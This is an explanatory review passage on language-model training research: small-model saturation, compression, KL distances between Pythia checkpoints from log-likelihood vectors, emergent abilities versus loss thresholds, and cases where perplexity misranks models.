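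Low rank was harmful in at least one situation. Some of the smallest models, trained with weak weight decay, had a good loss despite an extremely low effective rank, but they got much worse when Kulkarni and colleagues rounded the models' weights to save memory.

### Is rank still part of the cause?

The 2026 experiments show that a low-rank output layer is not enough to make loss rise, and that saturation is not a general property of small language models. Godey and colleagues had not claimed that it was. They noted that only Pythia had suitable checkpoints, and that OPT's 125-million-parameter model might not have saturated, because its last-layer vectors had not lined up.

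Kulkarni and colleagues call low effective rank "neither necessary nor sufficient" to explain saturation, but their runs provide evidence only about whether it is sufficient. Showing that it isn't necessary would require a run in which the loss rises while the effective rank stays high. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model might be such a case, but researchers disagree about whether it got worse.

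The collapse in effective rank may still have harmed Pythia because it was sudden. Effective rank fell slowly in the low-rank OLMo model, whose other layers may have had time to adjust. Some other problem may also have caused both the collapse and the rise. Kulkarni and colleagues suspect parallel attention, and they found that the largest singular value of Pythia's weights was much higher than in their own models. But they used different training software, which may have introduced other differences, and they report only one matched run. Training Pythia with sequential attention, and the OLMo model with parallel attention, would show whether parallel attention is the cause.

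Researchers could also use the public checkpoints to test whether the collapse causes the loss to rise. They could resume training the 160-million-parameter Pythia model from just before the collapse and keep its largest singular value from growing. The collapse would be at least part of the cause if the loss kept falling, and a symptom if the loss rose anyway. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest limiting the singular values as a remedy, but they didn't try it, and they describe their evidence as observational.

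### Smaller models compress less

Conklin and colleagues found that, late in training, small and large models also differ in the information their internal vectors carry. They measured how much these vectors reveal about the preceding text and about the text that follows. A model that produces the same vector after "sofa" as after "couch" has discarded some information about its input, but this will rarely make its predictions worse. They call this compression, and it is greatest when a model keeps only what helps it predict.

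The study tracked OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 10,000 samples of web text. All three at first stored more and more information about the text that came next. The two larger models then slowly discarded information about their input and came close to the theoretical limit, where everything they retain about the input is useful for prediction. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this second phase began as the loss levelled off. The smallest model completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the limit.

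Results for Pythia from Conklin and colleagues show that there is no fixed size below which models fail to compress, although they conclude that models with fewer than 7 billion parameters struggle to do so. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model did compress, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still taking in information at the end of training. The difference may lie in the amount of training text. The smaller Pythia model had about 210 tokens per parameter and the larger one 43, whereas the smallest OLMo 2 model had 4,000. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs to be larger to compress more data, which would fit these figures, but the comparison involves only a few models with different training methods.

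This may be consistent with the work on saturation, in which small models got worse because their vectors became too similar. Vectors can become more similar by losing distinctions that matter for prediction or ones that don't, and only the second kind of loss brings a model closer to the limit. Godey and colleagues also examined just the output layer and the vectors that enter it, while Conklin and colleagues averaged over all layers and found weak compression in a model with 1 billion parameters, more than twice the size of any Pythia model whose loss rose.

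Across 47 finished models, those closer to the limit tended to score better on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. Better data or longer training could produce both the compression and the higher scores, so the correlation doesn't show that compression improves a model. Earlier work cited by Conklin and colleagues found that simpler networks can generalize well without compressing, and that whether they compress can depend on the mathematical function their units use.

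## Comparing checkpoints by their likelihoods on many texts

Two checkpoints can have the same loss on a set of texts but assign different probabilities to every text in it. Suppose one checkpoint gives two short texts probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, while another gives each of them 0.1. The log-likelihoods (natural logarithms of these probabilities) are −0.693 and −3.912 for the first checkpoint and −2.303 for both texts for the second. Both checkpoints average −2.303, so an equal-loss comparison would match them, even though the first gives one text five times the probability that the second does and the other text only a fifth.

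If each text is an axis and each checkpoint a point, the two points are 2.28 apart. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to 10,000 texts and showed that, under certain conditions, the squared distance estimates the KL divergence between two models. Researchers can then compare checkpoints, random seeds and model sizes on one scale, although the larger distances are hard to interpret literally.

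### From log-likelihoods to a distance

Oyama and colleagues cut text from the Pile into passages of up to 1,024 bytes and drew 10,000 at random. They recorded each model's log-likelihood for every whole passage. The 10,000 numbers for a model form its log-likelihood vector. They then subtracted the model's average from each number. The resulting centred vector shows how much better or worse the model does on each passage than it does on average. In the example above, the centred vectors are (1.609, −1.609) and (0, 0).

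They also subtracted each passage's average over all models, which makes the numbers easier to interpret but leaves the distance between any two models unchanged. With N passages and centred values ξ, the estimate for models p and q is

KL(p, q) ≈ (1/2N) × Σ (ξ_p − ξ_q)²

This is half the variance, across passages, of the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods. For the two checkpoints in the example, it is 1.3 nats.

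The method takes little compute because it scores each model only once. Oyama and colleagues compared 1,018 models, or about 518,000 pairs, and scoring a model with 7 billion parameters took about ten minutes on one GPU. The models also don't need to share a tokenizer, because the method uses the probability of a whole passage. Fehlauer and colleagues compared seeds token by token, so they could only compare models with the same vocabulary.

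### Why half the variance approximates KL divergence

Let d be the log-likelihood of a text under p minus its log-likelihood under q. KL(p, q) is the average of d over texts drawn from p. The probabilities that q assigns to all possible texts add up to 1, so the average of e^(−d) over texts drawn from p must also be 1. When d is small, e^(−d) is close to 1 − d + d²/2. Taking averages, written E, gives

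1 ≈ 1 − E[d] + E[d²]/2, and therefore E[d] ≈ E[d²]/2

The left side of the last equation is the KL divergence. Since E[d] is much smaller than the typical size of d, E[d²] is almost the same as the variance of d. Finally, we replace texts drawn from p with the fixed passages, which is reasonable if both models are close to the distribution the passages came from. Oyama and colleagues give a more general proof that relies on the same condition.

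Real models don't meet this condition well, because small differences on each token add up over the few hundred tokens in a passage. Based on the figures in the next table, two Pythia runs that differ only in their seed typically differ by about 12 nats on a passage, a factor of more than 100,000 in probability. The formula can still work for such large differences if they are normally distributed, as sums over many tokens often roughly are.

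The formula works badly when a few texts account for most of the difference between two models. Suppose q gives a tenth of the texts drawn from p a log-likelihood 100 nats lower than p does, and agrees with p on the rest. The true KL divergence is 10 nats, but the formula gives 450. The formula can also miss a difference entirely. If q is identical to p except that it sometimes produces gibberish, its log-likelihood is lower than p's by the same small amount on every ordinary passage. Centring removes that amount, so the estimated distance is zero.

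Oyama and colleagues checked the formula in two ways. For Llama 2 and its chat version, they compared squared distances on each passage with the KL divergence summed over its tokens, and found a correlation of 0.89. For pairs drawn from 287 models that share Llama 2's tokenizer, the true divergence is too hard to compute, so they compared the distances with another estimate from the same models' token likelihoods and found a correlation of 0.90. These high correlations support using the distances to rank pairs of models, but they don't show that the values themselves are right.

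### Distances between checkpoints, seeds and sizes

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, used the same passages to measure how far Pythia models move during training. The paper has also appeared as *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They studied five sizes from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, plus seven repeated runs of the smallest, after leaving out the two runs with loss spikes. They divided the distances by the average passage length, 972 bytes, to make them comparable with other work.

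| Models compared | Distance (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, steps 10,000 and 11,000 | 0.069 |
| The same model, steps 50,000 and 51,000 | 0.053 |
| The same model, steps 100,000 and 101,000 | 0.023 |
| 410 million, final checkpoints with different seeds (average) | 0.11 |
| 1 billion and 1.4 billion, final checkpoints | 0.15 |
| 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion, final checkpoints | 0.21 |
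| 410 million and 6.9 billion, final checkpoints | 1.7 |
| Base model and fine-tuned version (median of 66 pairs) | 0.40 |
| Two models picked at random (median) | 2.2 |

The last two rows come from other model families. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, for example to answer questions or write code. The mean distance between a fine-tuned model and its base model was 1.5, well above the median, so a few models must have moved very far.

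The distance between seeds provides a baseline that the OPT study lacked. Going from 1 billion to 1.4 billion parameters changes the likelihoods only slightly more than a new seed changes those of the 410-million-parameter model. Going from 410 million to 6.9 billion changes them about 15 times as much. But the baseline comes from one size, and larger models may vary less between seeds. Repeated runs from the DataDecide and Delphi families, which *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses alongside Pythia's, could help.

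The larger distances can't be literal KL divergences. A value of 1.7 bits per byte would mean that encoding the larger model's text with the smaller model takes 1.7 bits more per byte than necessary. Kishino and colleagues estimate that encoding the passages takes only about 0.71 bits per byte in total. Even the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with the loss of 2.68 nats per token mentioned earlier, encodes text from the Pile in only around 1 bit per byte. The smaller model is probably much worse on some passages than on others, which inflates the variance as in the example above.

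After about step 10,000, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were generally within 0.07 bits per byte of each other at every model size. During the first 1,430 steps, while the learning rate was rising, most distances between neighbouring saved checkpoints were above 10. The later decline in distance may mostly reflect the falling learning rate. On Pythia's cosine schedule, the rate is about 99%, 76% and 29% of its peak at steps 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000. The first three distances in the table shrink in nearly the same proportion. A short distance late in training therefore doesn't show that a model has little left to learn.

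Kishino and colleagues also removed the 300 passages whose log-likelihood jumped most between neighbouring checkpoints. The largest jump was on a meaningless repeated string of symbols, and removing more passages made little difference. However, this filter would also remove a passage on which a model really improved suddenly, so the remaining data are poorly suited to looking for abrupt learning. Otherwise, the choice of passages within the same corpus seems to matter little. Distances between checkpoints computed on a fresh sample of 10,000 passages correlated at 0.99 with the original distances.

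### When seeds move apart and back together

The table compares seeds only at the end of training. Fehlauer and colleagues had followed seeds from the start and found that the runs became more alike, then less alike, and then, in the larger models, slowly more alike again.

The last stage began at around step 2,000, as the models got better at using distant text. Fehlauer and colleagues measured this by how much better a model predicted the 500th token when it saw the previous 400 tokens instead of 50. They suggest that induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what followed it, may make different runs more alike. The only evidence is that the two changes coincide. The learning rate also stopped rising shortly before the last stage began, and the researchers acknowledge that this rise may have affected the earlier stages.

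The pattern for next-token prediction on the Pile was broadly similar to the one for the models' preferences between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP. The predictions of MultiBERT models, which fill in missing words using the text on both sides, also became less alike and then slowly more alike again, although the models' public checkpoints start too late to show the first stages.

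By the end of training, 410-million-parameter Pythia runs with different random seeds agreed well on tokens with very low surprisal. Among all other tokens, agreement depended little on surprisal. The runs differed at least as much on nouns as they had before training, whether singular, plural or names. They generally became more alike on verbs, especially in simple forms such as the past tense. An average distance between runs therefore combines words on which they became more alike with words on which they did not.

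### Weights keep moving while likelihoods change little

Kishino and colleagues also compared movement in likelihoods with movement in the weights. Starting from a checkpoint at step t₀, they fitted the squared distance to a later step t with

squared distance ∝ (t − t₀)^c

In a random walk, where each step is independent of the last, the exponent c is 1, so the squared distance doubles when the time doubles. Physicists call growth with c below 1 subdiffusive and growth with c above 1 superdiffusive.

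Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between checkpoints grew as a power of the number of steps separating them, with an exponent of about 1 for the weights but only about 0.2 for the likelihoods. With ten times as many steps, the squared distance is therefore about 10 times as large in the weights but only about 1.6 times as large in the likelihoods. Early in training, the exponents were about 1.2 for the weights and 0.8 for the likelihoods. Although the distance in the likelihoods grew slowly by comparison, a distance of 0.023 bits per byte still corresponds to a typical shift of 5.6 nats on a passage, after subtracting the average change.

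The exponent for likelihoods was between 0.1 and 0.2 in smaller models and between 0.2 and 0.3 in larger ones. Larger models may still have been improving more steadily, but Kishino and colleagues don't investigate this. Each exponent was estimated from about ten checkpoints, spaced 1,000 steps apart over a 10,000-step window. The power law fitted the weights almost perfectly, but it explained an average of 85% of the variation in the likelihoods of the 410-million-parameter model.

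Kishino and colleagues offer two related explanations. Training tends to reach flat regions, where many changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Different weights can also produce identical predictions, because reordering a network's hidden units does not change its output. They call the path through likelihoods "folded" because weights that are far apart can give similar likelihoods.

The exponent would be just as low if checkpoints fluctuated randomly around a slowly moving centre. For example, if random fluctuations contribute 0.020 to the distance between any two checkpoints and steady change adds 0.001 per thousand steps, the distance is 0.021 after 1,000 steps and 0.030 after 10,000, which gives an exponent of about 0.15. This is consistent with weights swinging between the walls of a valley in the loss, and would explain why the distances shrink as the learning rate falls. Researchers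 could test this by running a short cooldown from each checkpoint before scoring the passages. If the fluctuations are responsible, the distances should become smaller and the exponent larger.

The first version of the paper also reported that the trajectories form spirals, with one turn every 12,000 to 30,000 steps. The later version attributes the spirals mainly to t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. The length of a turn changed with t-SNE's settings, so the spirals aren't evidence of cycles in training.

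### What the distances add to equal-loss comparisons

Before centring, the squared distance between two models, divided by the number of passages, is the sum of two parts:

(difference in average log-likelihood)² + variance of the differences

When models are compared at equal loss, the first part is zero on the text used to match them. The second part measures how much their likelihoods still differ. The overlapping OPT curves were averages over groups of tokens, so differences within a group could cancel. Squaring the difference for each passage prevents cancellation between passages, but differences on individual tokens within a passage can still cancel.

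Kishino and colleagues compared models of different sizes at the end of training, not at equal loss, so their distances include the effect of the larger models' lower loss. One could find the checkpoint of the 6.9-billion-parameter model that matches the final loss of the 410-million-parameter model, then measure the distance between that checkpoint and the final smaller model. A distance near 0.11 would suggest that, at equal loss, changing the size makes little more difference than changing the seed. The existing data provide some indirect evidence. The largest shared directions of change were similar at all five sizes, and the models differed mainly in smaller ones.

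The underlying vectors show which texts account for a distance, which the distance alone does not. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) averages them over each of 17 kinds of text in the Pile. Its method compares a 124-million-parameter model with a target model and gives more weight in training to the kinds of text on which the target does better. This brought the small model closer to Gemma-2B than training on the Pile's usual mixture did. In another experiment, training paths differed much more between two mixtures, one heavy in code and one in medical papers, than between two samples of the same mixture. This comparison relies on a t-SNE plot, which doesn't give the exact size of the difference.

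Similar distances can have very different practical effects, so it is harder to tell whether a given distance matters for behaviour. Rounding a model's weights to 8 bits moved it by a median of 0.44 bits per byte, slightly more than fine-tuning did. But rounding usually reduces accuracy very little, whereas fine-tuning can turn a model that merely continues text into one that follows instructions.

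Which models are closest also depends on what researchers measure. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how models distribute attention over the tokens of a document. Base models and their instruction-tuned versions agreed at 0.97, but Pythia models trained with different seeds agreed at only 0.82. When compared by likelihood, models with different seeds were closer together than base and fine-tuned models. The seed comparisons used longer documents and the two studies used different models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

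Centred likelihoods contain information about models' abilities. Across 996 models, Oyama and colleagues used them to predict average scores on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.98. They caution that prediction may be easier if very similar models, such as two versions of the same base model, appear in both the training and test data. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) brings the method closer to how people use models by scoring responses to prompts instead of plain passages. Because the responses are fixed, the method measures the probability each model assigns to them, not the quality of the responses the model would write itself.

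## Whether models with equal loss have equal abilities

Models that share their training data, tokenizer and architecture tend to get similar test scores once their losses match, whatever their size. Xia and colleagues found this for OPT. Du, Zeng and colleagues found the same for more than 30 models they trained themselves, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). The pattern is less reliable when models differ in data or architecture. In principle, any two models with equal loss can differ in how often they are right, because loss also depends on how confident they are.

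### Accuracy on 74 tasks

Xia and colleagues measured accuracy on the same 74 BIG-Bench tasks they had used in their search for text that small models prefer. The tasks, each with fewer than 1,000 questions, include calculating dates, detecting irony and matching Swahili proverbs with English ones. Each prompt showed two solved examples, picked at random from the same task, before the question. The researchers calculated how likely each answer option was as a continuation of the prompt and counted the most likely one as the model's choice.

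They adjusted these likelihoods for length, because options with more tokens usually have lower probabilities. For example, an option with two tokens of probability 0.1 and 0.4 has a total probability of 0.04, which is lower than that of a single-token option with a probability of 0.15. But its geometric mean per token is 0.2, so it ranks higher after the adjustment.

When Xia and colleagues plotted average accuracy against validation perplexity, the curves for all six model sizes largely overlapped. Smaller models did better than larger ones at equal compute, except for the 125-million-parameter model, but larger models did better at equal numbers of tokens or steps. These results are roughly what one would expect if accuracy depends mainly on loss, since loss curves for different sizes can cross when plotted against compute but not against tokens. The smallest model probably fell behind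 because it was already close to the lowest loss it could reach.

The averages may make the overlap look closer than it is. If the models were only guessing on some tasks, every size would score at chance on them at any loss. Accuracy on single tasks fluctuated a lot between checkpoints, though it roughly followed perplexity across sizes.

### Tasks with sudden gains

On some tasks, accuracy stays low in all but the largest models. To find such tasks, Xia and colleagues used two measures from BIG-Bench, linearity and breakthroughness, which the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as early indicators of emergent behavior. If I is the total improvement across model sizes and z is the change from one size to the next, the measures are

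linearity = I / √mean(z²)  and  breakthroughness = I / √median(z²)

If accuracy rises from 25% to 60% over six sizes in equal steps of 7 points, linearity and breakthroughness are both 5. If it instead rises by 1 point four times and then by 31 points, linearity is only 2.5 but breakthroughness is 35, because the one large jump does not affect the median. Xia and colleagues found that these measures did not separate the tasks well enough, so they also inspected the curves by eye and chose 12 linear tasks and 6 with sudden gains.

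On those six tasks, accuracy rose steeply once validation perplexity fell below 8, but the improvement was gradual from checkpoint to checkpoint. The comparison includes no final OPT model between 30 and 175 billion parameters, so gradual improvement during training can look like a jump between model sizes. Some of the tasks may also have been selected partly by chance, since an accuracy near 50% on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

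Xia and colleagues then tracked the perplexity of the correct and incorrect options separately. Both fell for most of training and moved apart only late. On the tasks with sudden gains, they began to move apart at a validation perplexity of about 8 in the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters. An invented question with two options shows why accuracy can stay flat before that:

| Checkpoint | Perplexity, correct option | Perplexity, incorrect option | Loss on correct option | Model's choice |
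|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 40 | 3.91 | Incorrect |
| B | 20 | 16 | 3.00 | Incorrect |
| C | 10 | 8 | 2.30 | Incorrect |
| D | 5 | 7 | 1.61 | Correct |

Between A and C, the correct and incorrect options both become five times as likely, and the model keeps choosing the incorrect one. Between C and D, the correct option doubles in probability, while the incorrect one gains only 14%. The model chooses whichever option is more likely, so it can improve without making wrong answers less likely.

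### Loss thresholds in a second set of models

Du and colleagues trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, about four fifths of them English and the rest Chinese. They tested a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 models with 300 million to 6 billion parameters on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each of these 28 runs completed its own learning-rate schedule, which avoids comparing unfinished runs.

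The tests covered six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese:

| Task | English dataset | Chinese dataset | When scores began to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | From the start |
| Likely next event | HellaSwag | ClozeT | From the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | From the start |
| What a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | From the start |
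| School and professional exams | MMLU | C-Eval | Below a loss of about 2.2 |
| Mathematical word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | Below a loss of about 2.2 |

When Du and colleagues plotted scores against training loss, the points from models of different sizes lay on roughly the same curve for each dataset, whereas plotting against compute gave separate curves for most datasets. The rank correlation between loss and score was about −0.95 or stronger on ten of the twelve datasets, and around −0.8 on MMLU and C-Eval. The evidence that size makes no difference at the same loss is the overlap between the models' points, which the researchers judged by eye. The correlations don't show this, because any score that improves during training will correlate with loss. A regression with both loss and size as predictors would show how much size still matters.

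On the exams and word problems, the three large models performed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. The four datasets share this threshold, but they are not independent cases, because GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and MMLU and C-Eval are both collections of exam questions. The 28 smaller models stayed near chance on all four, so the evidence for the threshold comes from three training runs.

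These results led Du and colleagues to redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher pre-training loss but present at lower loss. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had defined it as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. A single loss threshold can correspond to many size thresholds, depending on the amount of training data. By the refitted loss formula from 2024, reaching a loss of 2.2 takes about 2.8 billion parameters with 300 billion training tokens, but only 1.3 billion parameters with 3 trillion. The formula's constants come from another corpus, so these sizes are only an illustration.

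For the same reason, the loss threshold of 2.2 doesn't apply to other model families. It corresponds to a perplexity of 9, close to the 8 that Xia and colleagues found, but the two groups used different tokenizers and measured loss on different text. Du and colleagues suggest using a public validation set and adjusting for vocabulary size.

Du and colleagues also checked two model families trained by others. For Pythia, scores on six easier tests again fell on a common curve when plotted against loss. For Meta's first LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, they had to read losses and scores from published graphs. The largest model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first 10% of its training. They suspect that smoothing of the graphs distorted these early points. Another possibility is that the largest model's learning rate was still high, while smaller models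 had reached the same loss later in their schedules. They could not test the threshold with either family, because Pythia performs at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta had not published LLaMA's checkpoints or its training curves for these tests.

### Do sudden gains come from the metric?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued in 2023 that emergent abilities may be a mirage created by the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument, accuracy and exact match can jump while the underlying token probabilities improve smoothly. Exact match counts an answer as right only if every token is right. If an answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, the scores are:

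| Chance of getting each token right | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match score | 0.1% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

The model improves steadily from 50% to 70% per token, but its score stays below 3%. This could explain a late rise in GSM8K scores, since a model has to write out its reasoning and get the final number exactly right.

Multiple-choice accuracy can rise smoothly even though each question is scored right or wrong, because it is averaged over thousands of questions. Suppose that on two-option questions, the correct option's lead in log-likelihood is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy is 50% if the average lead is 0, 54% if it is 0.1, 69% if it is 0.5 and 84% if it is 1. So if accuracy stays at chance for a long time, the average lead is probably not growing.

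Du and colleagues tested the metric explanation on MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. One was the probability of the correct answer, which also stayed at chance level until loss fell to the threshold. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and 1 for the correct option or 0 for the others, so a lower score is better.

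The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues point out that it can do so without any knowledge of the questions. In a test where each of four options is correct equally often, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5. Always giving each option 0.25 instead lowers the score to 0.75, but the model still can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as real improvement, and the models reached those only once loss fell below the threshold.

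Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to four BIG-Bench tasks on which Schaeffer and colleagues had found smooth improvement in the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, in which case only the largest model did better than uniform guessing. They make a similar objection to the perplexity of correct answers, which can fall while incorrect answers also become more likely.

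This is a good reply for multiple-choice exams, but the continuous measures were not applied to GSM8K, where exact-match scoring could still account for the threshold. The scores in the flat part of the curves also have limited precision. C-Eval has 1,346 questions, so a chance-level score has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, and a slow early rise of one point could go unnoticed. MMLU has 14,042 questions and a standard error of 0.4 points, which makes its flat curve more convincing.

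The two sides also mean somewhat different things by "sudden". Du and colleagues' curves are flat and then climb gradually instead of jumping, which fits Xia and colleagues' finding that accuracy grows smoothly during training. The remaining dispute is whether the start of the climb can be predicted from models that have not reached it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps, but not all. For example, some discontinuities appear as two clusters of results among runs with different seeds. If only some runs have acquired an ability, the average across runs can rise gradually even though no single run does.

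### Equal predictions from different internal vectors

The studies by Xia and colleagues and by Du and colleagues tested models with prompts, so their results depended only on the models' predictions. Developers can also adapt a model to a new task by training it further, or by training a small classifier on the vectors it produces. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that models with nearly identical predictions can differ in how well they perform new tasks after this kind of training.

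To get such models, they generated training text from three sources whose true probabilities they could calculate: a random grammar, a process with hidden states that each emit certain tokens, and OPT restricted to its 2,000 most frequent tokens. They could then calculate the lowest possible loss and train models until their loss was close to it. The models predicted masked tokens from the text on both sides instead of predicting the next token. The tests included identifying hidden states or grammatical categories and, for models trained on the OPT text, two standard language tasks.

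Models with almost the same loss differed in three situations:

- Test accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones.
- Models trained normally did better than models trained with an extra objective meant to damage transfer without raising the loss.

Liu, Xie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss can transfer differently because the loss is flatter around some solutions than others. They proved that a common training method tends towards flatter solutions when several have the same minimal loss, and found that flatter models transferred better. Something else could have caused both the flatness and the better transfer in the experiments, but a separate proof for a simple artificial language links the two more directly.

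They also considered an extreme case, a model whose internal vectors are lists of the correct probabilities for the hidden token. This model would have the lowest possible loss, but classifiers did better with the vectors of ordinary trained models. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee that a model represents the underlying structure in a form that classifiers can easily use.

This doesn't directly contradict the results for prompts, because two models that gave every text the same probability would choose the same answers to every prompt, even if their internal vectors differed. Du and colleagues also object that large language models are far from the lowest possible loss, so these findings may not apply to them. But Liu, Xie and colleagues cite earlier work by Xie and colleagues in which larger models learned better from examples in a prompt than smaller ones with similar perplexity.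 That result conflicts with the overlapping OPT curves. Prompts full of worked examples are unusual text, and two models with the same average loss can predict unusual text differently.

### When data or architecture differ

Xia and colleagues expect the relationship between perplexity and accuracy to be less clear across corpora, or for models that look up documents or use only part of their weights for each token. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, which are closest to predicting text.

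Models with the same loss could have different abilities if they were trained on different data. A model trained mainly on code and one trained mainly on novels could have the same loss on a mixed validation set, but the first would probably do much better on programming questions. Shin and colleagues reported in 2022 that when the training corpus changed, models with lower perplexity were not always better at learning from examples in the prompt. Xia and colleagues note that this study used only four tasks and a few checkpoints. Architecture could also matter. Liu, Xie and colleagues cite work by Tay and colleagues in which a deep, narrow transformer did better than a shallow, wide one with the same loss. Du and colleagues point out that Tay and colleagues trained the models further on each task before testing them.

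Researchers still disagree about how well loss predicts task scores. Du and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who fitted a power law between perplexity and the average error over many tasks. Liu, Sun and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) and two other papers for the claim that overall loss does not directly correlate with task performance. Both views could be right, because averaging over many tasks removes much of the irregularity of single tasks. The work on likelihood maps suggests that a model's likelihoods on many separate texts may predict its scores better than its average loss does.

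### Do skills appear in the same order?

If accuracy on every task depended only on loss, models of all sizes would acquire skills in the same order as their loss fell. Liu, Sun and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea, the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, which holds that skills appear in a stable order across models and training corpora, with combined skills appearing no earlier than their parts. They compared the order of skills within each run, so they did not have to match losses between model families with different tokenizers and data.

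The study used 53 simple tasks and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as translating "hola" into English and then reversing the letters. A skill counted as acquired at the first checkpoint where the model got at least 80% of the answers exactly right. Copying and simple questions about who a pronoun refers to came first, followed by changes of case and word form, then translation and other knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last.

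The average rank correlation of 0.81 mentioned earlier covers 45 pairs of models, whose correlations range from 0.64 to 0.93. (The paper's text counts nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and the results table includes an additional Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.) Similar size often mattered more than being in the same family. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a correlation of 0.92 with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, but only 0.72 with the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The lowest correlation was between that 13-billion-parameter model and the smallest Pythia model tested, which has 410 million parameters. So the order is broadly similar across sizes but not identical.

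The correlation also depends on which skills the models never acquired, because Liu, Sun and colleagues placed all of those skills together at the end of each model's ranking. Two models that fail at the same hard tasks therefore count as agreeing on them, even though there is no evidence of when either model would learn them. Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart can also miss differences in the order in which models acquire the easiest skills.

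Liu, Sun and colleagues argue that agreement was lower with thresholds relative to each model's own best score because a weak model can reach such a threshold without being able to do the task. A model that never gets more than 4% of answers right, for example, reaches half of its best score at 2%. This is a reasonable defense of the fixed threshold, but it means that the stable order applies to reaching a useful level of accuracy and not to the whole learning curve.

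The three combined tasks that models learned before both of their parts all involved picking out the first letter of a word. This order may be due to a problem with that one task, since models process tokens rather than letters.

The models' internal vectors also partly reflected the order. For each task, Liu, Sun and colleagues extracted a vector from prompts the model answered correctly. They then predicted the learning curve of a combined task from the curves of tasks with similar vectors. On average, the predictions explained between 68% and 84% of the variation in a curve, depending on the model. However, the method needs correct answers to extract a vector, so it can't predict when a model will acquire a skill it doesn't yet have.

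### One wrong token in a long text

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that a model can have a very low perplexity on a sequence that it gets wrong. Their example is a copying task in which the model reads a string of zeros and ones and then has to repeat it exactly.

The proof relies on an earlier result by Pasten and colleagues (2025), which applies to transformers with most common ways of encoding word positions. If two inputs of the same length end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions, the model's output probabilities for them are almost the same. The argument then has four steps:

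1. Suppose the model confidently copies some string, however long it gets.
2. Change one bit of the string. In a string of N bits, this changes only about 1/N of the input, so for large N the model's probabilities barely move.
3. The model therefore still outputs the original string, and gets the changed bit wrong.
4. Only one of the N predictions is bad. Its loss has an upper limit because the software does not let probabilities fall all the way to zero, so its effect on the average shrinks towards nothing as N grows.

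Suppose the model gives every correct bit a probability of 0.999, except for the changed bit, which gets 0.001. The perplexity is 2.0 with 10 bits, 1.07 with 100 bits and 1.008 with 1,000 bits, although the copy is wrong each time.

Veličković and colleagues saw the predicted pattern in a small transformer that they trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and in Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. They compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1. As the strings got longer, their perplexities came closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply. Gemma's results were noisier, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

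The problem comes mainly from averaging the loss over tokens, as Veličković and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the wrong bit has a loss of 6.9 nats, which would be obvious from the per-token losses. Ordinary text is also less strict than copying, since one badly predicted word seldom makes a passage wrong. But in a calculation or a program, one token can decide whether the result is correct, and a change in loss on that token will hardly affect the average.

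### More confident but less accurate

Perplexity can also rank models wrongly when there is only one prediction to make and no averaging over a long text. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers, always gives its choice the same probability c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its average loss is

L = −a log c − (1 − a) log(1 − c)

The table shows three hypothetical models.

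| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| Moderate | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 1.65 |
| Very confident | 92% | 0.999 | 0.554 | 1.74 |

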